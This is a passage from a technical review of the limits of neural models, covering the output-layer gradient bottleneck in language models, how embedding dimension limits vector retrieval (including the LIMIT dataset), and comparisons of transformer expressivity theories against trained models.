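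| Rank D of output layer | Average benchmark score (weighted) | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.4 | 407 |
| 128 | 44.9 | 73 |
| 512 | 47.7 | 43 |
| 1,024 | 48.5 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement came below D = 1,024, a range that only small language models use. The 16-fold difference is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical large model would gain from a wider output layer. The experiment also cannot separate the two bottlenecks, because a low-rank output layer restricts both the predictions a model can express and the gradient it receives.

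Godey and Artzi designed a second experiment to rule out limited expressivity as an explanation. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to repeat what it has seen. They trained a transformer of width D = 576 on 41 million tokens, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest one the model did not learn the task properly at any learning rate they tried. A width of 576 is more than enough to represent a solution, so this is a failure of learning, but that alone does not establish that the gradient bottleneck caused it.

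### How much of the lost gradient was usable

The gradient that reaches h is exact, since it accounts for how every small change in h affects the loss. The part of the error that doesn't reach h corresponds to changes in the scores that no change in h could produce with the current output matrix W. That part still contributes to training, because the gradient for W is (p − y)hᵀ, which uses all V entries of the error.

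*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) confirmed this on a small model that predicts text one byte at a time. Removing the missing part from the updates to W raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89.

Murugan also separated the two effects that the low-rank output layers had combined. One set of models kept the full output layer and its normal updates, but sent a lower-rank gradient back to the rest of the network. Another set had a low-rank output layer, as in Godey and Artzi's experiment. The increases in loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs, were:

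| Model | Rank | Lower-rank gradient only | Low-rank output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, D = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, D = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, D = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, D = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient did less harm in every case, and about a third as much in the larger model. Even this harm does not demonstrate a natural bottleneck, because Murugan deleted directions in which h could have moved, whereas an ordinary output layer deletes only directions in which h could not move. The larger model had only 2.3 million weights, so the proportions may differ in models a thousand times that size.

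Murugan offers a different explanation for the SpamLang failure. Each sequence contains only one symbol, so with 131,072 symbols the model saw an average of just 4.9 separate sequences per symbol. Murugan trained a very simple model to learn an arbitrary pairing of symbols, with the same total number of predictions in each run. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy with 128 one-token sequences per symbol, but only 26.6 per cent with two 64-token sequences.

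This explanation is also incomplete, because too few examples per symbol may explain why the model failed to learn the symbols one by one, but not why it failed to find the general rule. A model must see each pair to learn an arbitrary pairing, but SpamLang's rule also applies to unseen symbols. If each token uses the same vector for input and output, a network that passes its input straight through can repeat any symbol. Godey and Artzi tried both shared and separate vectors and found little difference.

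Attempts to recover the missing signal have not helped so far. Godey and Artzi tried three changes to training, including one that pushed the columns of the output matrix towards being perpendicular, and all three slowed learning. Murugan tested several extra routes for sending the error back, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

### Output layers that copy

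The mixture of softmaxes does not remove the gradient bottleneck, because any output layer that reads only h sends back just D numbers. In October 2026, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, proposed adding a second output layer that points to earlier positions in the text. It scores and weights these positions as an attention head does. A token's copying probability is the total weight on the positions where it appears. The model then mixes the two distributions:

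p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary(v) + λ p_copy(v)

The network computes the mixing weight λ separately for each prediction. The copying layer scores only the positions in the text so far, which are usually far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary. Its score gradient therefore loses less of its norm during backpropagation, especially near the start of a text.

With the copying layer, a small transformer learned SpamLang for every vocabulary up to about 512,000 symbols. The ordinary model reached 34 per cent accuracy on the largest vocabulary. But SpamLang only requires copying an earlier token, so the copying layer supplies the solution as well as another path for the gradient.

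The models also improved on ordinary text. At 1.7 billion weights, models with full attention reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster, using about 3 per cent more computation. Their average score on standard benchmarks rose from 62.5 to 63.1.

Godey and Artzi also tested where the gains came from, using models with 135 million weights. They stopped the copying layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network. Perplexity was 16.34 for the ordinary model, 15.85 with the copying layer, and 16.22 with the copying layer and its gradient blocked, so about three quarters of the gain in loss depended on that gradient. This fits their theory, as does the finding that the full copying models also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy. However, blocking the gradient also prevents the network from learning hidden vectors that suit copying, which could reduce the gain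 even if there were no bottleneck.

In the other test, they trained models on bytes. With 257 possible outputs and D = 576, the output layer has neither a rank limit nor any lost gradient. The copying layer did not improve results, although the model used it at least as much as before. This suggests that the gains depend on a large vocabulary, but the test removes both bottlenecks at once, so it cannot show which one matters. It also changes the task, because a repeated byte carries much less information than a repeated word, and 2,048 bytes cover only about a quarter as much text as 2,048 tokens.

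## Embedding dimension as a limit on document retrieval

A search engine that compares vectors has a rank limit like the one on a language model's token scores. It represents each document with one vector, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long, and these vectors have to rank the documents correctly for any query. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University proved that short vectors cannot do this reliably for every possible set of answers, and showed that leading models fail at a very simple search task. In 2026, researchers sharpened the theorem and found that vector length explains little of that failure.

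### Retrieval with one vector per document

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector of d numbers, called an embedding. A search system encodes all its documents in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system encodes it as a vector u, scores each document vector v by the inner product u·v, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Most systems scale all vectors to length 1.

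The scores of all documents for all queries form a table of rank at most d. Retrieval only requires the relevant documents to score higher than the others for each query, which is much easier than matching probabilities, as a language model must. The rank this requires depends on a second table, which has +1 wherever a document is relevant to a query and −1 elsewhere. The sign-rank of this second table is the lowest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. The smallest d that allows the documents to be ordered correctly for every query is either the sign-rank or one less.

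### How dimension limits the possible answers

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered n documents and supposed that a user might ask for any set of k of them. For each set, some query vector must score every document in the set at least g higher than every document outside it. The gap g is the margin. They proved that this is possible only if

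C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 2/g)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof compares the query vectors for two different sets. Some document a is only in the first set, and some document b is only in the second. The first query scores a at least g above b, and the second scores b at least g above a. Since all the vectors have length 1, the two query vectors must be at least g apart. Balls of radius g/2 around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + g/2. A ball's volume grows as the d-th power of its radius, so at most (1 + 2/g)^d of them fit.

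For a billion documents and a margin of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the vectors need at least 17 dimensions for pairs, 81 for sets of ten, 713 for sets of 100 and 6,177 for sets of 1,000. Most large search engines use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

The theorem assumes that every set of k documents is a possible answer, but no collection of real queries comes close to covering every set. The QUEST benchmark has 3,357 queries, while its 325,000 documents form about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of 20. Weller and colleagues reply that users can combine unrelated documents with a word such as "or", as in a QUEST query for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand.

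"On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" also tests how well training could do under ideal conditions. Instead of training an encoder, it uses gradient descent to directly adjust a vector for each document and a query vector for each pair of documents. For each embedding dimension, the number of documents grows until training can no longer make every query rank its own pair first. This happened at 14 documents with 5 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to the results predicts a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, which would be too few for web search. But the second prediction extends the curve to about 90 times the largest dimension tested.

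### The LIMIT dataset

To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only these 46 documents.

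Recall is the percentage of the relevant documents that a system returns. The table gives recall among the top 100 results for the full dataset and among the top two for the small one:

| Model | Dimensions | Full dataset, top 100 | Small dataset, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
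| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | One per word | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 is a classic formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. It suits LIMIT because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms, BM25's recall fell by almost 90 per cent. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents in its prompt.

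Longer vectors did help some models. Cutting Promptriever's vectors to 32 numbers lowered its recall on the small dataset from 54.3 to 6.1 per cent. But Qwen3's recall was nearly the same with 1,024 numbers as with 4,096.

The theorem cannot explain these failures, because 12 dimensions were enough for the directly trained vectors to retrieve every pair of 46 documents, and the encoders had at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures suggest other weaknesses in the models.

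### Five dimensions for any number of documents

If any margin above zero is acceptable, the required dimension does not depend on the number of documents at all. For pairs, we can give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 3 and 7, we use the polynomial

−(t − 3)²(t − 7)²

which is zero at t = 3 and t = 7 and negative at every other whole number. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus a weighted sum of t, t², t³ and t⁴. These four weights form a query vector that ranks documents 3 and 7 above all the others.

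Sets of k documents need 2k dimensions in the same way, plus one more if the vectors are scaled to length 1. The underlying result dates from 1985, and two studies from 2026 applied it to the debate about LIMIT: *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues). Every LIMIT query has two answers, so five dimensions are enough for the whole dataset, even with vectors of length 1. Weller and colleagues stated their limit without a margin in the first version of their paper, and they accept in an appendix to the later version that the number of dimensions needed without a margin depends only on k.

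This possibility result needs extremely precise numbers. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated a margin that the construction guarantees. For pairs from 50,000 documents, it is about 10⁻²⁰, while standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶.

In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues also proved that with many documents the margin cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. This limit is 0.71 for pairs and 0.1 for sets of 100. A margin of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents, so the figures of 713 and 6,177 dimensions above are for a task that no vectors can perform.

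Bangachev and colleagues determined how many dimensions a margin close to this maximum requires. The results for retrieving every set of k documents from n are:

| Required margin | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 2k + 1 are enough for any n |
| A chosen value g | At least log C(n, k) / log(1 + 2/g) |
| Close to the maximum, 1/√k | Order k log(n/k), both necessary and sufficient |

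The last formula grows slowly with the number of documents. For pairs, going from a million documents to a trillion only doubles it. The proof that this many dimensions are enough takes vectors with the best margin in a very high-dimensional space and projects them onto randomly chosen directions. The projection roughly preserves the lengths of certain averages of document vectors, and those lengths determine the margin. The theorem gives the rate of growth but no practical constant, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether 1,000 dimensions are enough for a particular collection.

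The margin matters in practice because encoders are imprecise, and with a tiny margin, a slight change to a document can make it rank below an irrelevant one. A larger margin also lets engineers store each number in a vector with fewer digits, which saves memory. Bangachev and colleagues proved that if every set of k documents has a margin of g, then every set of up to k + gk documents is also retrievable with the same document vectors. With k = 100 and a margin of 0.1, this covers sets of up to 110.

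### The effect of the training loss

Weller and colleagues' directly trained vectors needed far more than five dimensions, and Bangachev and colleagues traced this largely to the loss function. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a common loss that raises the relevant documents' scores relative to the others'. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question.

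With InfoNCE, the required dimension again grew with the number of documents. With the sigmoid loss, training succeeded at close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and produced larger margins. The cubic curve therefore describes what training with InfoNCE achieved, not a limit on what the vectors can represent. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the sigmoid loss is lowest exactly when the vectors separate relevant from irrelevant documents by a margin, which is not true of InfoNCE.

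Wang and colleagues found a similar gap by fixing each query vector as the average of its relevant documents' vectors and training only the document vectors. This restriction cannot lower the number of dimensions required. Yet the number they needed grew at most logarithmically with the number of documents, whereas Weller and colleagues found polynomial growth when they trained the query vectors as well.

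Both experiments trained vectors directly, so they do not show that real encoders would improve as much. Weller and colleagues say that developers of text encoders almost never use sigmoid losses because these losses perform worse.

### What existing document vectors could support

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues measured how well existing encoders' document vectors could support retrieval. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to look for the best possible query vector for each query. They call the resulting recall the geometric capacity of the index.

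A query vector q ranks a relevant document x above an irrelevant document y if q·(x − y) is positive. A perfect query vector therefore has a positive inner product with every such difference. A ranking support vector machine (SVM), an older method for learning to rank, was designed to find such a vector. When none exists, the SVM looks for one with small errors. The recall of the vector it finds is a lower bound on the capacity, since a better vector may exist.

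Wikum and colleagues applied this method to 20 datasets: LIMIT, 12 from BRIGHT (a benchmark of questions that require reasoning), and seven from BEIR (a varied collection of search tasks). They encoded the documents with DistilBERT, a small model with 768-dimensional embeddings, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 4 billion weights and 2,560-dimensional embeddings. On the test queries, capacity was above 95 per cent on 17 of the 20 datasets for both models.

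They then fine-tuned the query encoders and tested them on new queries, returning as many documents as each query had relevant ones. Both encoders had recall below 50 per cent on 17 of the 20 datasets, and the larger one was below 25 per cent on 11. These are some of the results as fractions of the relevant documents:

| Dataset | Capacity of Qwen3 index | Qwen3, training queries | Qwen3, new queries | Multi-vector model, new queries |
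|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.068 | 0.998 |
| BRIGHT, biology | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.189 | 0.240 |
| BRIGHT, economics | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.276 | 0.197 |
| BEIR, financial questions | 0.995 | 0.824 | 0.363 | 0.285 |
| BEIR, Quora | 0.984 | 0.942 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

On LIMIT, the Qwen3 encoder learned the correct pair of documents for all 700 training queries but found only 6.8 per cent of the answers to the other 300. All 46 relevant documents appeared in training, so unfamiliar documents do not explain the low recall. The multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, recalled 99.8 per cent on the same 300 queries. Its scoring rule matches words in the query directly with words in the document, which is what LIMIT requires. On BRIGHT, however, its average recall on new queries was about 18 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for Qwen3.

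Even random document vectors would have high capacity when each query has only a few answers. Among 50,000 random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the sum of any two typically has an inner product of about 1 with each of them and at most about 0.2 with any of the rest. That sum is a nearly perfect query vector for those two documents, but a trained encoder could not predict it from the text of a new query. The capacity results therefore rule out dimension as the main obstacle on these datasets, but they do not show that the document vectors are arranged so that an encoder can predict good query vectors from text.

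The low scores also depend partly on the experimental setup. The BRIGHT datasets had only 53 to 135 training queries each, and Wikum and colleagues used one fine-tuning method with fixed settings. They acknowledge that better query encoders may exist.

### Why the encoders fall short

S and colleagues tested several explanations for the poor results of single-vector models on LIMIT. They first replaced its attributes with single-token nouns that had clearly different meanings, since an encoder might confuse "iced tea" with "black tea". This raised the models' top-ten recall only from about 1 to 3 per cent.

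Fine-tuning on LIMIT raised recall from about 1 to 40 per cent. S and colleagues concluded that LIMIT's long lists of unrelated items differ too much from the models' training data, and that how the models measure similarity does not match the rule for relevance. Weller and colleagues had concluded the opposite, because their fine-tuning raised recall in the top ten to at most 2.8 per cent. They trained on separate examples with other attributes, while S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random, which may explain part of the difference. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, single-vector models lost more than 40 per cent of their recall on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, while multi-vector models lost about 1 per cent.

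Another cause is the size of the collection, because an irrelevant document is more likely to score highly by chance when there are more documents. In a rough model, every attribute has a random direction and a document's vector is the scaled sum of its 48 attributes. In 768 dimensions, an irrelevant document then outscores a relevant one about 0.2 per cent of the time, or around 100 documents in LIMIT. In 4,096 dimensions, this almost never happens. More dimensions therefore reduce noise even where far fewer are enough to represent the answers. S and colleagues proved that in a simple model of this kind, multi-vector scoring is much less sensitive to the number of attributes.

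Wikum and colleagues proved that some query encoders are hard to learn even when the document vectors are ideal. In their task, a query is a string of P bits that record which of P keywords it contains. Each document has a short binary code, and its vector is the same code written with ±1. A hidden rule assigns a set of keywords to each position in the code. The query's bit at that position is the parity of the number of those keywords it contains. A document is relevant if its code differs from the query's in at most a fixed number of places.

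A small network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute these parities and achieve perfect recall. But a statistical query (SQ) learner, which receives only averages over the training data, needs a number of queries exponential in P to do noticeably better than returning random documents. As with subset parity, a learner that can use individual examples avoids this difficulty, because Gaussian elimination recovers the hidden rule from about 2P examples.

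Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived. Under its rule, replacing one keyword can completely change which documents are relevant, whereas people who search for a "waterproof insulated jacket" and a "lightweight waterproof jacket" probably want similar results. The theorem shows that good document vectors do not guarantee a learnable encoder, but it does not establish that this kind of hardness caused the low benchmark scores.

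### Where dimension does matter

Very short vectors clearly harm ordinary retrieval. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 encoders with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. They measured a loss for picking out a relevant passage from 256 random ones and found that it closely followed the curve

loss = A / d^α + δ

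where A, α and δ depend on the model and the task. For a model with 41 million weights, the fitted curve falls from 1.28 at 32 dimensions to 0.38 at 256 and 0.35 at 1,024, and can never go below 0.34. Beyond about 1,000 dimensions, a larger model helped much more than a longer vector. On two tasks unlike the training data, the benefit was less regular, and some models got worse as their vectors grew.

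Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) prove a much sharper limit in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*. It concerns comparisons of the form "item i is closer to j than to k", of which a random arrangement satisfies half. For any large enough D, they construct a set of comparisons that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely, but of which every embedding whose dimension is below a certain fraction of D satisfies barely more than half.

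The comparisons in the proof are random, so they contain no pattern that would allow a shorter vector to represent them. Real text does seem to contain such patterns. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite experiments in which removing a random half of an embedding's dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 per cent, and performance fell sharply only after about 90 per cent of them were removed.

They also proved a limit on computation. Finding an embedding in any dimension that satisfies noticeably more than half of the comparisons is NP-hard in the worst case, even if a one-dimensional embedding satisfies almost all of them. Their proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, which was then unproved. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*, so the hardness result no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

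*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (Balne, Upadhyay and colleagues at Walmart, 2026) attributes 40.2 per cent of 500 failed product searches to insufficient embedding dimension. The paper's own estimates make this doubtful, because its lower bound for the product collection is only about 50 dimensions and the encoder had 768. Its remedy changed the training loss and kept the dimension the same, which raised recall in the top 100 from 83.0 to 84.9 per cent. For LIMIT, its lower bound is one dimension, so by its own analysis dimension does not explain the failures there.

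The case for a real limit is stronger when queries have very many relevant documents. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* and the later *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) both compare single-vector and multi-vector embeddings. The later paper constructs a task for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank all the relevant documents first, while multi-vector embeddings of polynomial size suffice. Queries in such a task must have an enormous number of relevant documents, because 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has k of them. On ANDOR, a benchmark from the same paper, fine-tuning improved single-vector models only slightly but multi-vector models substantially.

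Wikum and colleagues measured the lowest capacity on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers with an average of 494 relevant documents per query. The SVM reached a recall of 0.49 with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and 0.74 with Qwen3's 2,560. For k = 494, 2k + 1 is 989, which is more than DistilBERT's 768 dimensions.

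## Seven theories of transformer ability tested on the same tasks

Besides theorems about single functions such as parity, there are general theories of which tasks a transformer can and cannot do. These model the transformer in different ways, so they often disagree. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared seven of them with the results of small trained transformers and pretrained language models on the same tasks. C-RASP, a theory based on counting, agreed most often with the results for small transformers, but several of its correct predictions of failure were based on the wrong reason. For the pretrained models, predicting failure in every case would have matched the results better than any of the seven theories.

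### What each theory keeps and leaves out

Two of the theories assume hard attention, in which each head reads a single position. Causal transformers, in which each position sees only earlier ones, recognise exactly the star-free languages if they use hard attention and no positional encoding. Star-free languages are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise without counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. These languages can depend on the order of events in a string, but they do not include majority or parity.

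AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. It contains everything that hard-attention transformers can compute when each position can attend to the whole input. It excludes majority and parity.

TC0 adds gates that test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which makes both functions easy. TC0 circuits can compute anything a soft-attention transformer can if the transformer's numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Theorists believe that these transformers can't compute everything in TC0, so "easy" under this theory means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

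C-RASP takes the opposite approach. It is a small programming language, and every program in it translates into a soft-attention transformer. Information moves between positions only through counts. For majority, a program counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. To check whether brackets of a single type are balanced, let open(i) and close(i) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position i, and count the places where too many have closed:

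bad(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with close(j) > open(j)

The string is balanced if, at its end, bad is zero and open equals close. In the translated transformer, each count becomes an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far. C-RASP therefore leaves out attention that depends on content, such as finding the stored item that matches a query. Altabaa and colleagues proved that a single softmax head can look up one of 2^m stored items with a width of only m + 2, while the number of counts a C-RASP program needs for this grows at least like 2^m/m. For about a million items (m = 20), m + 2 is 22 and 2^m/m is about 52,000.

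Two theories measure communication and put no limit on the computation at each position. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats the transformer as many machines, each with room for only a small part of the input. A task is easy under MPC if the machines can finish it in a fixed number of rounds of messages. A task is easy under the second theory, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), if, wherever the input is cut in two, the answer can be worked out from the second part, a fixed number of bits about the first part, and a fixed number of tokens picked from the first part. Parity is easy under BAPO because one bit records whether the first part has an odd number of 1s. Majority is hard because a count needs about log n bits, which grows with the input length n. No theorem connects BAPO to actual transformers.

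Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory is the only one of the seven about learnability. It labels a function hard if its average sensitivity to single-bit flips grows in proportion to the input length. It covers only functions of uniformly random bits, so it applies to fewer than half of the tasks.

### How precision and attention change the class

Part of the disagreement comes from small differences in what counts as a transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) distinguishes unique hard attention, which attends to a single position, from average hard attention. Average hard attention averages over all positions that tie for the highest score, so it can count. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, also called softmax attention.

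Numerical precision also affects what a transformer can compute. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers that use exact real numbers can solve some undecidable problems, which no computer program can solve. In one example, a transformer compares the share of 1s in a string with an uncomputable number stored in its weights.

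Even with exact numbers, transformers cannot compute some functions that depend only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts in a string of length n grows like n⁵, and a function may assign either answer to each combination. Dooley and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed size can fit arbitrary answers on a set of at most order n⁴ inputs, however its weights are chosen. So for some of these functions, no transformer works at every length.

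Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that most of the design choices don't affect what a padded transformer can compute. A padded transformer receives filler symbols after its input, which give it more room for parallel computation. The number of fillers can be any polynomial in the input length n. With fixed numeric precision, padded transformers compute exactly AC0, and with precision that grows like log n bits, they compute exactly TC0. As long as each position has enough bits in total to distinguish it from the others, neither the width nor the choice between softmax and average hard attention makes a difference. Precision matters because computing a threshold gate requires counting, and a fixed number of bits can't store an arbitrarily large count.

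| Attention | Precision | Other assumptions | What the transformers compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | Causal, no positional encoding | Exactly the star-free languages |
| Unique hard | Any | Each position sees the whole input | Part of AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Fixed | Padding, width growing like log n | Exactly AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Growing like log n | Padding | Exactly TC0 |
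| Softmax | Growing like log n | No padding | At most TC0 |
| Softmax | Exact | None | Some undecidable problems, but not every function |

The exact results for padded transformers allow different weights for each input length, provided that a simple program can generate them, whereas a trained model uses the same weights for all lengths. Svete and colleagues also conjecture that transformers without padding cannot solve every problem in either class. If they are right, TC0 overstates what ordinary models can compute.

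### Nineteen tasks and three tests

Altabaa and colleagues chose 19 tasks on which the theories often disagree, and supplied new proofs where a theory had no established label for a task. The tasks include:

- majority, parity, and checking whether all or any of the bits are 1
- the same kinds of function on a few fixed hidden positions, or on positions named in a query
- binary addition
- balanced brackets of one or two types, with limited or unlimited nesting
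- repeated lookup, called k-hop induction
- questions about graphs, such as whether a given edge exists or a path joins two points.

In the in-distribution test, one of three, a four-layer transformer of width 256 was trained and tested on inputs of the same size n, with n from 8 to 256. Training used between 256 and 65,536 examples, always with 2,048 weight updates, and five random starts.

In the length generalisation test, each model was trained on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. The test covered 27 configurations, from three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, again with five random starts each.

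In the last test, five pretrained language models received a description of each task and three solved examples. Reasoning was switched off, and sizes went up to 128.

Most tasks used a rescaled accuracy, on which the best constant answer scored 0 and perfect answers scored 100 per cent. A result counted as easy if it reached 90 per cent at the largest size. In the length generalisation test, the same model also had to reach 90 per cent at every smaller size.

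A task counted as easy if even one training run succeeded. For example, parity of a few hidden positions counts as easy in distribution, although at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. An easy result therefore shows that training can find a solution, not that it usually does. A hard result may depend on how much training was allowed. Checking whether all or any of the bits at queried positions are 1 was too hard at size 256, but seemed learnable with more data.

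### The scores and a simple baseline

The table shows how often each theory's labels agreed with the results. The last row is a baseline that labels every task hard:

| Theory | Tasks labelled hard | In-distribution (of 19) | Length generalisation (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
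| TC0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 19 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Except for sensitivity, theories that label more tasks hard rank higher in distribution. TC0 and MPC label almost everything easy and do worse than the baseline in all three tests. AC0 and BAPO beat the baseline by a single task in one test. Star-free clearly beats it in distribution but ties with it in length generalisation. C-RASP is the only theory that beats the baseline in both tests of small transformers, and no theory beats the baseline on pretrained models.

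C-RASP's tendency to predict failure explains only part of its score. If we shuffled its labels at random among the tasks, they would match on average about 10 results in distribution, 8 in length generalisation and 11 on pretrained models. The actual labels match 16, 13 and 12, so they help predict the results of small transformers but barely help with pretrained ones. These numbers are small, and related tasks, such as the three versions of k-hop induction, tend to count for or against a theory together.

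The scores for sensitivity are not comparable with the others. Sensitivity labels only parity hard, so in each test it gets exactly one more task right than labelling every task easy would. Its easy label for addition is also an artifact of defining the task as checking a proposed sum, whereas the transformers in the experiments had to write out the sum. Among random strings of bits, almost every proposed sum is wrong and stays wrong after one bit is flipped, so the average sensitivity is close to zero.

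### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

The majority task provides the clearest evidence against modelling transformer attention as hard attention. The task is hard under the star-free, AC0 and BAPO theories, yet small transformers learned it and generalised to length 256. Soft attention can average over the whole input, which these theories don't account for.

The star-free, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity theories correctly predicted failure on parity. But when the model was trained on 65,536 examples of 8 bits each, its accuracy on those same examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared many times in training. A limit on expressivity at long lengths cannot explain a failure on strings this short, so the cause is more likely the optimisation difficulty already described for parity. The 2,048 updates may also have been too few, since some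 of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned much longer parities.

In one-hop induction, the model must find the previous occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol after it. For the string "c a b d a", the answer is b. Only C-RASP classifies this task as hard, and it was wrong, since small transformers learned the task and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to length 256. Altabaa and colleagues take this as evidence that a good theory must include attention that depends on content.

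The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the strings were generated. Each symbol is one of four and always differs from the one before it, so the chance that the last symbol does not occur among the previous ten is (2/3)⁹, about 3 per cent. A model that uses only the previous ten symbols would therefore pass the test at any length. Base C-RASP cannot refer to nearby positions, but an extended version can, so a program in that version could pass the same way.

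Two-hop induction repeats the lookup from the new position, and three-hop induction repeats it again. Small transformers solved the two-hop task only at size 8 and never solved the three-hop task. These failures count as a successful prediction for C-RASP, but its proof applies equally to one-hop induction, which the transformers learned.

C-RASP also labels a task hard whenever a query names the positions to read, because it cannot retrieve an item from a growing list. The transformers learned to return the symbol at one queried position at every size, but failed when they had to combine the symbols at several positions. Of the ten tasks that C-RASP correctly labeled hard in the in-distribution test, five got that label because C-RASP cannot do this kind of lookup.

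Edge existence is another of the five. The model receives a list of a graph's edges and must determine whether a particular edge is in it. Small transformers failed when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the query to the front and labelled each edge in training as a match or not. With both changes, the same kind of transformer solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87 per cent. One configuration generalised from 32 nodes to 256. The failure was therefore one of learning, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra labels from that of moving the query.

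The star-free, C-RASP and BAPO theories correctly predicted failure on large addition problems, while AC0, TC0 and MPC did not. Accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between random starts, which again suggests a difficulty in learning. The main results also used a demanding format in which the model writes the most significant digit first, before working through any carries. Other researchers have trained transformers to add much longer numbers by giving related positional encodings to digits with the same place value.

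The correct "easy" labels have a similar weakness. Under TC0, every task that the small transformers learned is easy, but so are nine that they failed to learn in distribution, so the label does not explain the successes.

### Why C-RASP might predict length generalisation

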